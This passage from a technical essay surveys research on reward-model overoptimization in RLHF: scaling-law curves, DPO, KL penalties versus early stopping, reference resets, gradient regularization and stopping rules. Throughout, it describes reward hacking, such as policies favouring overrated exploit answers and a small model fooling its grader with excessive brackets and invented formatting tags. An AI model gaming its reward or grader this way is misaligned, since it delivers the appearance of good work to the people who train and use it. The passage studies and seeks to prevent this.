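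Their model gives each dimension i a true weight wᵢ and each evaluated dimension a reward weight rᵢ. The system divides a fixed budget of effort as though it valued the dimensions as follows:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

λ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with β. It stands for how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' goals, which the system has to some degree made its own. From the first four axioms Wang and Huang prove that the unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than they should, that the overall division of effort is wrong, and that the result is worth less to the designers than the best one possible. No particular λ is needed, so long as it is above zero.

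The proof is sound, but the axiom about limited evaluation assumes more than it appears to. Wang and Huang write that a reward model with a single score covers just one dimension, however complex it is inside. Yet a single score could be the correctly weighted sum of all N dimensions, and a system that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. The division of effort depends on whether the score responds to each dimension in the right proportion, not on how many numbers the evaluator returns. The theorem applies if some dimensions have no effect on the score. That is plausible for many tasks, but it does not follow from evaluation being finite.

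One of their corollaries is also wrong as stated. It predicts that an evaluated dimension will get too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight. But total effort is fixed, so only the relative weights matter. If there are two dimensions and the evaluation covers only one, that dimension gains exactly the effort the other loses, however small its reward weight is.

Could a KL penalty lower λ? In one special case it does so exactly. Imagine that the reference policy is itself the result of tilting some neutral policy towards the true weighted quality, with strength s. Penalized training adds a second tilt towards the evaluation, with strength 1/β. The combined weight on each dimension is then s·wᵢ + rᵢ/β, with rᵢ equal to zero where there is no evaluation. Dividing by the total strength s + 1/β puts this into Wang and Huang's form, with

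λ = 1/(1 + sβ).

With s = 1, λ is one half at β = 1 and one fifth at β = 4. A stronger penalty or a better reference policy lowers λ, but it stays above zero for any finite β, so the theorem would still apply.

This holds only if the reference policy's sole leaning is towards what the designers want. If it also has unwanted tendencies, raising β preserves them, and no value of λ in the model describes that. The special case also differs from Wang and Huang's model, in which the amount of effort is fixed and only its division changes. Raising β lowers the total strength s + 1/β along with λ, so the policy makes fewer mistakes of emphasis but also improves less on the neutral policy. In their model, a system with λ = 0 would do ideal work without any reward, so there would be no reason to train it on one. A trainer can therefore use the model to understand why a reward distorts behaviour, but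 not to choose the best β.

Their proposed way of measuring λ, comparing how a system behaves when it is and isn't being evaluated, adds another difficulty. A policy that learned flattery in training will probably flatter in both conditions. The comparison would then put λ near zero even though the reward had badly distorted the policy. A trainer who used this estimate to judge a KL penalty could conclude that almost any β was strong enough.

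## How true utility rises and then falls as the proxy is optimized

In the three-answer example, true utility rises and then falls because one bad answer has a very high score. We can find out only by experiment whether trained reward models make errors of that kind, and such experiments are expensive because people would have to judge the policy's answers again at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model instead of human judges.

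### A gold model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model to score pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, on a scale where the reference policy averages zero.

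They optimized the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in the main experiments. The other was best-of-n, which samples n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer, ignoring ties. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The average of ln u over winning answers is −1/n, so

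KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ten answers give 1.4 nats and a thousand give 5.9.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, so "true utility" in these experiments is the score given by another fallible reward model.

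### The two curves

Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b how strongly overoptimization pulls the score down. Both depend on the reward model.

For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold score is a − 2b·d, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 with a value of b·d. It falls back to zero at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. At twice the peak's KL divergence, a policy keeps 83 percent of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 92 percent with reinforcement learning.

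Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new gold scores followed the predicted curve. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

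### The same pattern without a reward model

Some methods train on human comparisons directly. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the tilted policy and solves for the reward:

U(y) = β·ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β·ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO uses the remaining log-ratios to predict which answer people prefer, and adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the comparisons. The policy is then its own reward model and has no separate score to exploit, so one might expect no overoptimization.

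In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. The gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset. With all three methods, this share first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer, overoptimized least.

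The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fits these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fits about equally well. The data therefore confirm that true utility rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each policy, used as a reward model, predicted people's preferences. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length, which DPO tends to exploit, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

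### What moves the peak

A larger reward model postpones the decline. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training, and using them to train new reward models, could also help. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to k successive reward models that each cover an equal share of the distance d, with the same coefficients every time. The gold score becomes d(a − b·log d + b·log k), so its peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail beyond some value of k. It must fail at some point, because otherwise a trainer could reach any score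 by changing reward models often enough.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though four passes over the same data were no better than one. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to measure how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2 percent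 of the variation and a linear fit in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form remains open. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The peak rises slowly under either logarithmic form. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 500 to 250,000, raises √log M by only 41 percent.

Aouad and colleagues model training as picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2·ln m). A KL budget of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so they recommend a budget that grows like log M. Their theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why true utility then falls. Their proxy is the best estimate of quality that the comparisons allow, and a policy that maximizes such an estimate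 does no worse on average than the reference policy, so real proxies must be worse estimates.

A proxy that predicts the gold model more accurately does not always train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using a language model to judge which of two drafts was better and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. On stories written by people, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 on a chess-style Elo scale and then fell to 501. A version of the reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy also trained a better policy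 than a later version with 82.3 percent. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

Raychev and colleagues have reason to be cautious about their gold ratings too. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When a different judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from training with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

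Policy size has no consistent effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and gained less than a smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With the direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues saw the smallest policy overoptimize almost immediately and the largest much less. This may be because a larger policy in DPO is also a larger reward model. Raychev and colleagues saw the reverse with reasoning judges of a fixed size. Their largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, but a larger policy may move further in each step.

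### The exact gain from a tilt

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived at Apple what the fitted curves leave unexplained, for the ideal case in which training reaches the tilted policy π\*. They start from the same expression for U that DPO uses. Averaged over the tilted policy's answers, it gives β·KL(π\*‖π₀) + β·ln Z. Averaged over the reference policy's answers, it gives −β·KL(π₀‖π\*) + β·ln Z. Subtracting the second from the first,

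gain in U = β·[KL(π\*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π\*)].

The sum in brackets adds the KL divergences in both directions and is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.196 and 0.099, which add up to 0.295, and the expected proxy reward rises by that amount, from 0.103 to 0.398. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal, and the gain is again proportional to √KL.

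A second formula covers the true utility, or anything else we might want to measure:

gain in V = Cov(V, exp(U/β)/Z)

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers, and the tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β)/Z. At β = 1, these factors in the example are 0.82, 2.22 and 44.6. The improved answer contributes 0.099 × 2.22 × 1 = 0.220 to expected true utility, and the exploit contributes 0.001 × 44.6 × (−5) = −0.223. Their sum is −0.003, down from 0.094 before training.

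Because the formula uses only the reference policy's answers, a trainer can estimate the effect of training in advance. In Apple's tests, about a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. Estimating the gain in V also requires true scores for those answers, and the sample can miss a rare exploit. In the three-answer example, a sample of a thousand answers contains no exploit about 37 percent of the time, and the trainer would then estimate an improvement at every β.

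### Harmful errors and harmless ones

Since U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Training on the proxy therefore gives the policy that a perfect reward would produce, with each probability multiplied by exp(X/β) and then rescaled. At β = 1, a perfect reward would leave the exploit with a probability of about 6 in a million. The exploit's reward error is 9, so training on the proxy multiplies that probability by e⁹, or about 8,100, which raises it to 4.5 percent after rescaling. At β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

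Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the true utility lost by training on U instead of V as

loss = Cov(V, w·[1 − exp(X/β)/E\*(exp(X/β))]), with w = exp(V/β)/E(exp(V/β)).

The covariance and the average E are over the reference policy's answers, and E\* is an average over the answers of the policy trained on V. If X is the same for every answer, the term in square brackets is zero and there is no loss.

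They conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. The factor exp(X/β) does grow this way, but the loss also depends on which answers the errors favour. Suppose that X is independent of V under the reference policy. The second tilt then promotes overrated answers whether they are good or bad, so the distribution of V is the same as it would be under a perfect reward, and the loss is zero. Some of the KL divergence is still wasted on the errors, and the wasted share is half if V and X are normal with equal variances. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, which heavy-tailed errors can prevent.

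Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking how good an answer is likely to be, given its proxy score. If V and X are independent and normal, the answer is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X])·Var(V)/[Var(V) + Var(X)].

If the proxy reward is true utility plus independent normal noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true utility on average. More noise makes that fraction smaller but never negative, so selecting for a higher proxy score would not lower true utility on average. But the gold scores, which stand in for true utility, fell while the proxy scores rose, so independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation.

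Some researchers suspect that the decline in true utility comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Apple's paper describes another way for a large error to arise. If people compare helpful answers only with each other, and refusals only with each other, a reward model could add 5 points to every helpful answer and subtract 5 from every refusal without changing its predictions about any of those comparisons. Collecting more of them would therefore not reveal the error. At β = 1, it would multiply the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

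### KL spent and reward gained

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also reaches a far larger one before overoptimization sets in. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Changes to a policy that affect neither score, such as preferring one synonym to another, also add to the divergence. The same KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

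Monteiro Paes and colleagues had an exact limit on reward, so they could measure how far each method fell short of it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. Besides PPO and DPO, they tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the best gain in reward within 9.1 nats on the safety task and 8.0 nats on the summarization task.

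| Method | Safety: gain | Share of limit | Summaries: gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

For PPO on summaries, two other settings reached about 0.21, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues set them aside as too noisy. The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because it was trained on the preference data used to build the reward model, not on the model's scores. It also favors best-of-n, which used a lot of compute to come close to the limit at high KL, generating almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

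These results measure the reward that the methods were optimizing, not true utility, so they do not test the formula for the loss. A method can fall far below the limit on a faulty reward and still serve the designers better. In the three-answer example, best-of-27 and the tilted policy at β = 0.6 both have a KL divergence of about 2 nats. The tilted policy gets more proxy reward, 1.66 against 1.02, but its expected true utility is −1.54, compared with 0.78 for best-of-27. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same if the exploit scored 1.1 instead of 4, whereas the tilted policy favors the exploit more strongly the more the proxy overrates it.

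### When the decline is certain

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows true utility to decline when a policy pursues a proxy hard enough, but also allows it to rise throughout. Whether it declines depends on the answers the proxy ranks highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate the theorem by citing it as proof that the decline is inevitable.

For best-of-n, let V(u) be the average true utility of answers that score higher on the proxy than a fraction u of the reference policy's outputs. Expected true utility rises at first if V(u) and ln u have a positive covariance under the reference policy. As n grows, the selected answer comes from closer to the top of the proxy ranking, and expected true utility approaches V(1). It must therefore decline at some point if V(1) is lower than the expected true utility at some finite n. If the highest-scoring answers are also the best ones, it does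 not decline, even if the proxy misranks many lower-scoring answers.

Khalaf and colleagues show that the turning point satisfies

∫₀¹ V(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

The solution in the three-answer example is about 27, which is why best-of-27 did so well. To use the equation, a trainer scores a sample of answers with both the proxy and a more trusted judge, estimates V(u) and solves for n.

They tried this with proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some cases. When the gold score rose and then fell, they could locate the peak. When a proxy's scores disagreed with the gold model's throughout, the best choice was to keep the reference policy. They also tested a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an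 artificial test, they made the proxy misleading on only the top 5 percent of answers. With its randomness tuned, the soft version got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Some runs end before the gold rating starts to fall. In one series with a judge that answered immediately, Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty in DPO from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Even the policy trained with the weakest penalty had moved less than about 1 nat from its reference policy. A trainer who saw only the proxy's ratings could not have known whether to weaken the penalty further, because those ratings can keep rising both before and after the gold rating peaks.

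## Stopping early, and whether a KL penalty does more

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments without a KL penalty, but they also tried penalties of several strengths on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, with a proxy reward model of the same size. Penalized policies had the same gold scores as unpenalized ones at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy towards better answers. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. Training without a penalty and stopping sooner would have given the same gold score.

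The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. Since U = V + X, the entire increase was reward error. A trainer who watched only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty was helping.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO itself discouraged large updates, which slowed the growth of the KL divergence from the reference policy. This effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

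When readers asked how the team had checked the equivalence, the team replied that they had only observed the gold-score curves overlapping, and that they were less confident in this result than in the others. They had no data at hand on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped one at the same KL divergence resembled each other. Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy, and equally good on average, but give quite different answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicts the finding, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence.

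### When stopping and penalizing coincide

In one idealized form of training, the two are exactly equivalent. Suppose that training raises ln π(y) at a rate of U(y) − E[U], the amount by which a response's score exceeds the policy's current average. After a time t, ln π(y) has grown by t·U(y) plus a constant that is the same for every response, so

πₜ(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(t·U(y)).

If the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, natural gradient ascent without a KL penalty produces the tilted policy with β = 1/t after training for time t. Training for twice as long therefore has the same effect as halving β.

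Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. If the policy has one adjustable number for each response, that number changes at a rate of π(y)·(U(y) − E[U]), so training changes common responses first. In the three-answer example, the improved answer's number at first rises about 23 times as fast as the exploit's. By the time the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, the improved answer has 95 percent of the probability and the exploit less than 0.1 percent. Expected true utility is then about 0.95, compared with −1.54 for the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. The exploit eventually takes over, but only after dozens of times as much training. If the exploit were common and the improvement rare, gradient ascent would reach the exploit first.

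A language model's responses share parameters, so neither calculation describes real training. Together they show that the equivalence depends on how the policy changes during training, and that we can't tell from the KL divergence alone whether stopping early is better or worse than a penalty.

A KL penalty is like a lower bonus rate, and early stopping is like a ceiling on the bonus, past which more measured output earns nothing. These two pay schemes can also have the same effect. In Holmström's manipulation example, an agent paid the full rate up to a ceiling reaches it with the least effort by mixing real work and manipulation in the same proportion as an agent on a lower rate. The schemes differ when the worker can plan around the ceiling, as the salesperson with a monthly target does. Early stopping avoids this problem because an ordinary training update follows the current reward,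 regardless of when training will end.

### Resetting the reference policy

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the route taken in training matters for language models too. Its experiments used reference resets, a technique from earlier work on training models to reason. After every 200 training steps, the current policy becomes the new reference policy, and the KL penalty is measured from there. Each round therefore applies the same weak incentive again, starting from whatever behavior the last round produced.

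In theory, resets add nothing that a weaker penalty could not. If every round reaches its tilted policy, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(U/β), and after k rounds

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(k·U(y)/β).

A single round with a penalty of β/k has the same target as k rounds with a penalty of β. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 2 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 1, and its expected true utility is slightly below zero.

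Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model that labelled the comparisons and judged the results. They trained one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with β = 0.3 and resets, and another with β = 0.06 and no resets. The two should match after about five rounds. At 1,200 steps the two models had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. When they plotted gold scores against the KL divergence from the initial model, no fixed β matched the resets, so the single curve that Gao and colleagues found did not hold here.

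They also tried lowering β to β/k in round k while keeping the original reference policy, which gives each round the same target as resets do. This worked better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
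| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy's parameters makes the average reward drop. If true utility differs little between similar answers, a proxy reward that differs a lot between them must be wrong about some of them. In each round, the gradient of the average proxy reward first grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round therefore began with a more accurate proxy.

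If flatness is what helps, a trainer can ask for it directly. Gradient regularization drops the KL penalty and maximizes

E[U] − γ·‖∇E[U]‖²,

where ∇E[U] is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness. To estimate its effect, the trainer computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step along the gradient, and compares the two. In one experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little beside the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

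Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The figures are the percentage of answers the judge preferred to reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
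| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

All of the training runs in this table used early stopping, so the second and third rows show what a KL penalty adds to it. The penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points, whereas it would have added nothing if its only effect were to stop training early. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the penalized results use the best of several values of β, and an unpenalized run has no β to tune. For the 3-billion-parameter model, where the gain was largest, the best was chosen from only two values.

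The difference in training algorithms may explain the conflict with the earlier result. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with a single update per batch of answers, which had no equivalent of the mechanism in PPO that slows changes to the policy. An explicit KL penalty may help more when nothing else slows those changes.

The evidence for resets is weaker on AlpacaFarm than on summaries. Resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three model sizes. In three complete repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they did better only once. Gradient regularization beat the ordinary penalty every time.

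The differences were larger on grade-school mathematics problems when a small language model graded the answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty cut its true accuracy from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Training with a KL penalty instead raised accuracy to 55.5 percent, and training with gradient regularization raised it to 67.8 percent, though the strength of neither was tuned for this task. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fool the grader with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags.

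Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization does not guard against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. For example, a reward model that overrates every long answer by the same amount gives the policy no steep gradient to avoid.

### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop. They studied small decision problems in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Policies that never choose at random lie at the corners. For example, a problem with two states and two actions has four frequencies, but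 constraints on them reduce the polytope to a polygon.

A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the frequency with which it takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies, and expected reward rises at a constant rate along it. The proxy reward and the true utility are directions with an angle between them.

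Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this is a straight line along the proxy direction, and moving along it also raises true utility if the proxy direction is less than 90 degrees from the true utility direction. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can go no further that way, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That new direction may lower true utility.

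For example, let both reward vectors have length 1, with an angle of 30 degrees between them. Inside the polytope, each unit of movement in the proxy direction adds 1 to the proxy reward and cos 30° = 0.87 to true utility. Suppose the policy then hits a face whose perpendicular lies between the two directions, 20 degrees from the proxy and 10 degrees from the true reward. Sliding along the face to increase the proxy adds only sin 20° = 0.34 to it per unit of movement, and lowers true utility by sin 10° = 0.17.

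True utility can fall in this way only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular. The proxy gain per unit of movement never increases along the path, so the risk of such a fall tends to grow with each new face.

The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true utility. Training stops at the first step for which

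(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

With θ = 30°, the threshold in the example is 0.5. Training may continue inside the polytope, where each unit of movement raises the proxy reward by 1, but it stops at the face, where each unit of sliding raises it by only 0.34. Like β, the threshold sets the minimum gain required for further movement, but it depends on how wrong the proxy could be.

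The rule is pessimistic because θ limits the size of the angle between the proxy and the true direction but doesn't specify which side of the proxy the true direction is on. If the true direction in the example were on the other side, 50 degrees from the perpendicular to the face, sliding along the face would have raised true utility by 0.77 per unit, and stopping would miss that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, a walk beside a cliff, random problems with up to 512 states, and branching trees. They mixed pairs of random reward functions in different proportions to produce proxies at various angles from the true reward. As training pressure increased, true utility rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the runs, and the stopping rule removed the decline in every case.

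However, stopping early also lost true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10 percent in the random problems to 44 percent beside the cliff. The losses varied widely between runs. The median loss in the random problems was only about 0.1 percent, while half of the cliff runs lost more than 42 percent. In some runs stopping increased true reward, by as much as 62 percent. About four in five runs would not have declined anyway, so much of the loss came from stopping runs that did not need it.

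The guarantee also depends on θ, which the researchers could calculate in their experiments because they had generated both reward functions. If a trainer in the example believes θ is 10 degrees when it is really 30, the threshold falls to 0.17. Sliding along the face earns 0.34, which is above the threshold, so training continues while true utility falls. In the worst case, the policy does as badly as it would with no stopping rule. Setting θ too high is safer because it only makes training stop too soon.

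A second method from Karwowski and colleagues changes the objective instead of stopping training early. It rewards the part of a policy's frequency vector that points along the proxy and penalizes the part at right angles to it, more heavily when θ is larger. This gives the best worst-case result among all policies, not just those on one training path. A KL penalty applies to movement in every direction, including straight along the proxy.

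For a language model answering one prompt, the frequencies are the probabilities of the responses. The angle is then a poor guide, because it gives every response the same weight. In the three-answer example, the proxy reward and the true utility are 157 degrees apart, even though their covariance under the reference policy is positive. The angle gives the exploit as much weight as the plain answer, although the exploit has only a thousandth of the reference probability. An estimate of θ from experts' ratings of ordinary answers could therefore be far too low.

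Some evidence points to sudden turns in language-model training, though in the model's parameters and not in its response probabilities. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main direction of the updates stays consistent in training runs without reward hacking but rotates sharply in runs with it. As a remedy, the paper proposes confining updates to directions that the trainer already trusts.

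### Choosing the moment in practice

The simplest way to stop in time is to collect fresh human ratings throughout training and stop when they fall, but this is expensive. Reusing the stopping point from an earlier run is cheaper but unreliable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models learning to write code and found that the step at which reward hacking became dominant varied substantially, even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. How often a model hacked at the start did not determine when hacking became dominant.

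They therefore built a simulator that learns from a few smaller training runs and predicts a range of times when hacking is likely to begin under a new training recipe. They used it to choose the order of a fixed set of training tasks, and found orderings that allowed 96.6 percent more training before hacking began.

Another option is to watch for hacking during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that used a statistical detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting answers did better in GPT-4 comparisons than those from a run with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting which policies training can reach, whereas a detector leaves the policy free to move until hacking is detected. The advantage depends on the detector recognizing the kind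 of hacking that occurs.

### A separate ceiling for each score

When a proxy reward combines several scores, a single stopping time may suit none of them, because each score can stop being useful at a different point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gave each score its own limit. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched the reply in the dataset, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. No people judged the replies; an average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety stood in for true utility.

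Training on either score alone made this evaluation rise and then fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call a score's value at the turning point its proxy point. They fitted a surface to the results of all the runs and found that the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the scores are correlated. Using this pair as limits gave better results.

The method looks for a policy whose average scores reach both limits and that stays as close as possible to the reference policy. Training raises each score's weight while the score is below its limit and lowers the weight once the score is above it. In one version the weight can fall only to zero, so a score past its limit adds no further reward but can still drift upwards. In another version the weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

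Both versions did better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and fixed weights, and the second finished slightly ahead. Each method had the same number of preliminary runs for choosing its weights or limits, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Performance also held up better than PPO's when training lasted three times as long. When the limits were 10 percent too low, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. Limits 10 percent too high let training push the scores past the point where they were useful, and the final result was also worse.

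Finding the limits requires some access to true utility. To reduce the number of runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits during a single run, checking the evaluation measure each time the policy reached a new pair. This search performed well and saved a lot of computation, but the attainable limits covered such a small range that it may have started near a good pair.

This is the closest of these methods to a ceiling in a pay contract. With two or more scores, separate weights can hold one score back while another continues to rise. Adjusting β can't do this, because lowering it strengthens the pull of every score in the same proportion. With only one score, the advantage disappears. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version with a single reward model, where choosing the limit amounts to choosing β,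 just as choosing a KL budget does.

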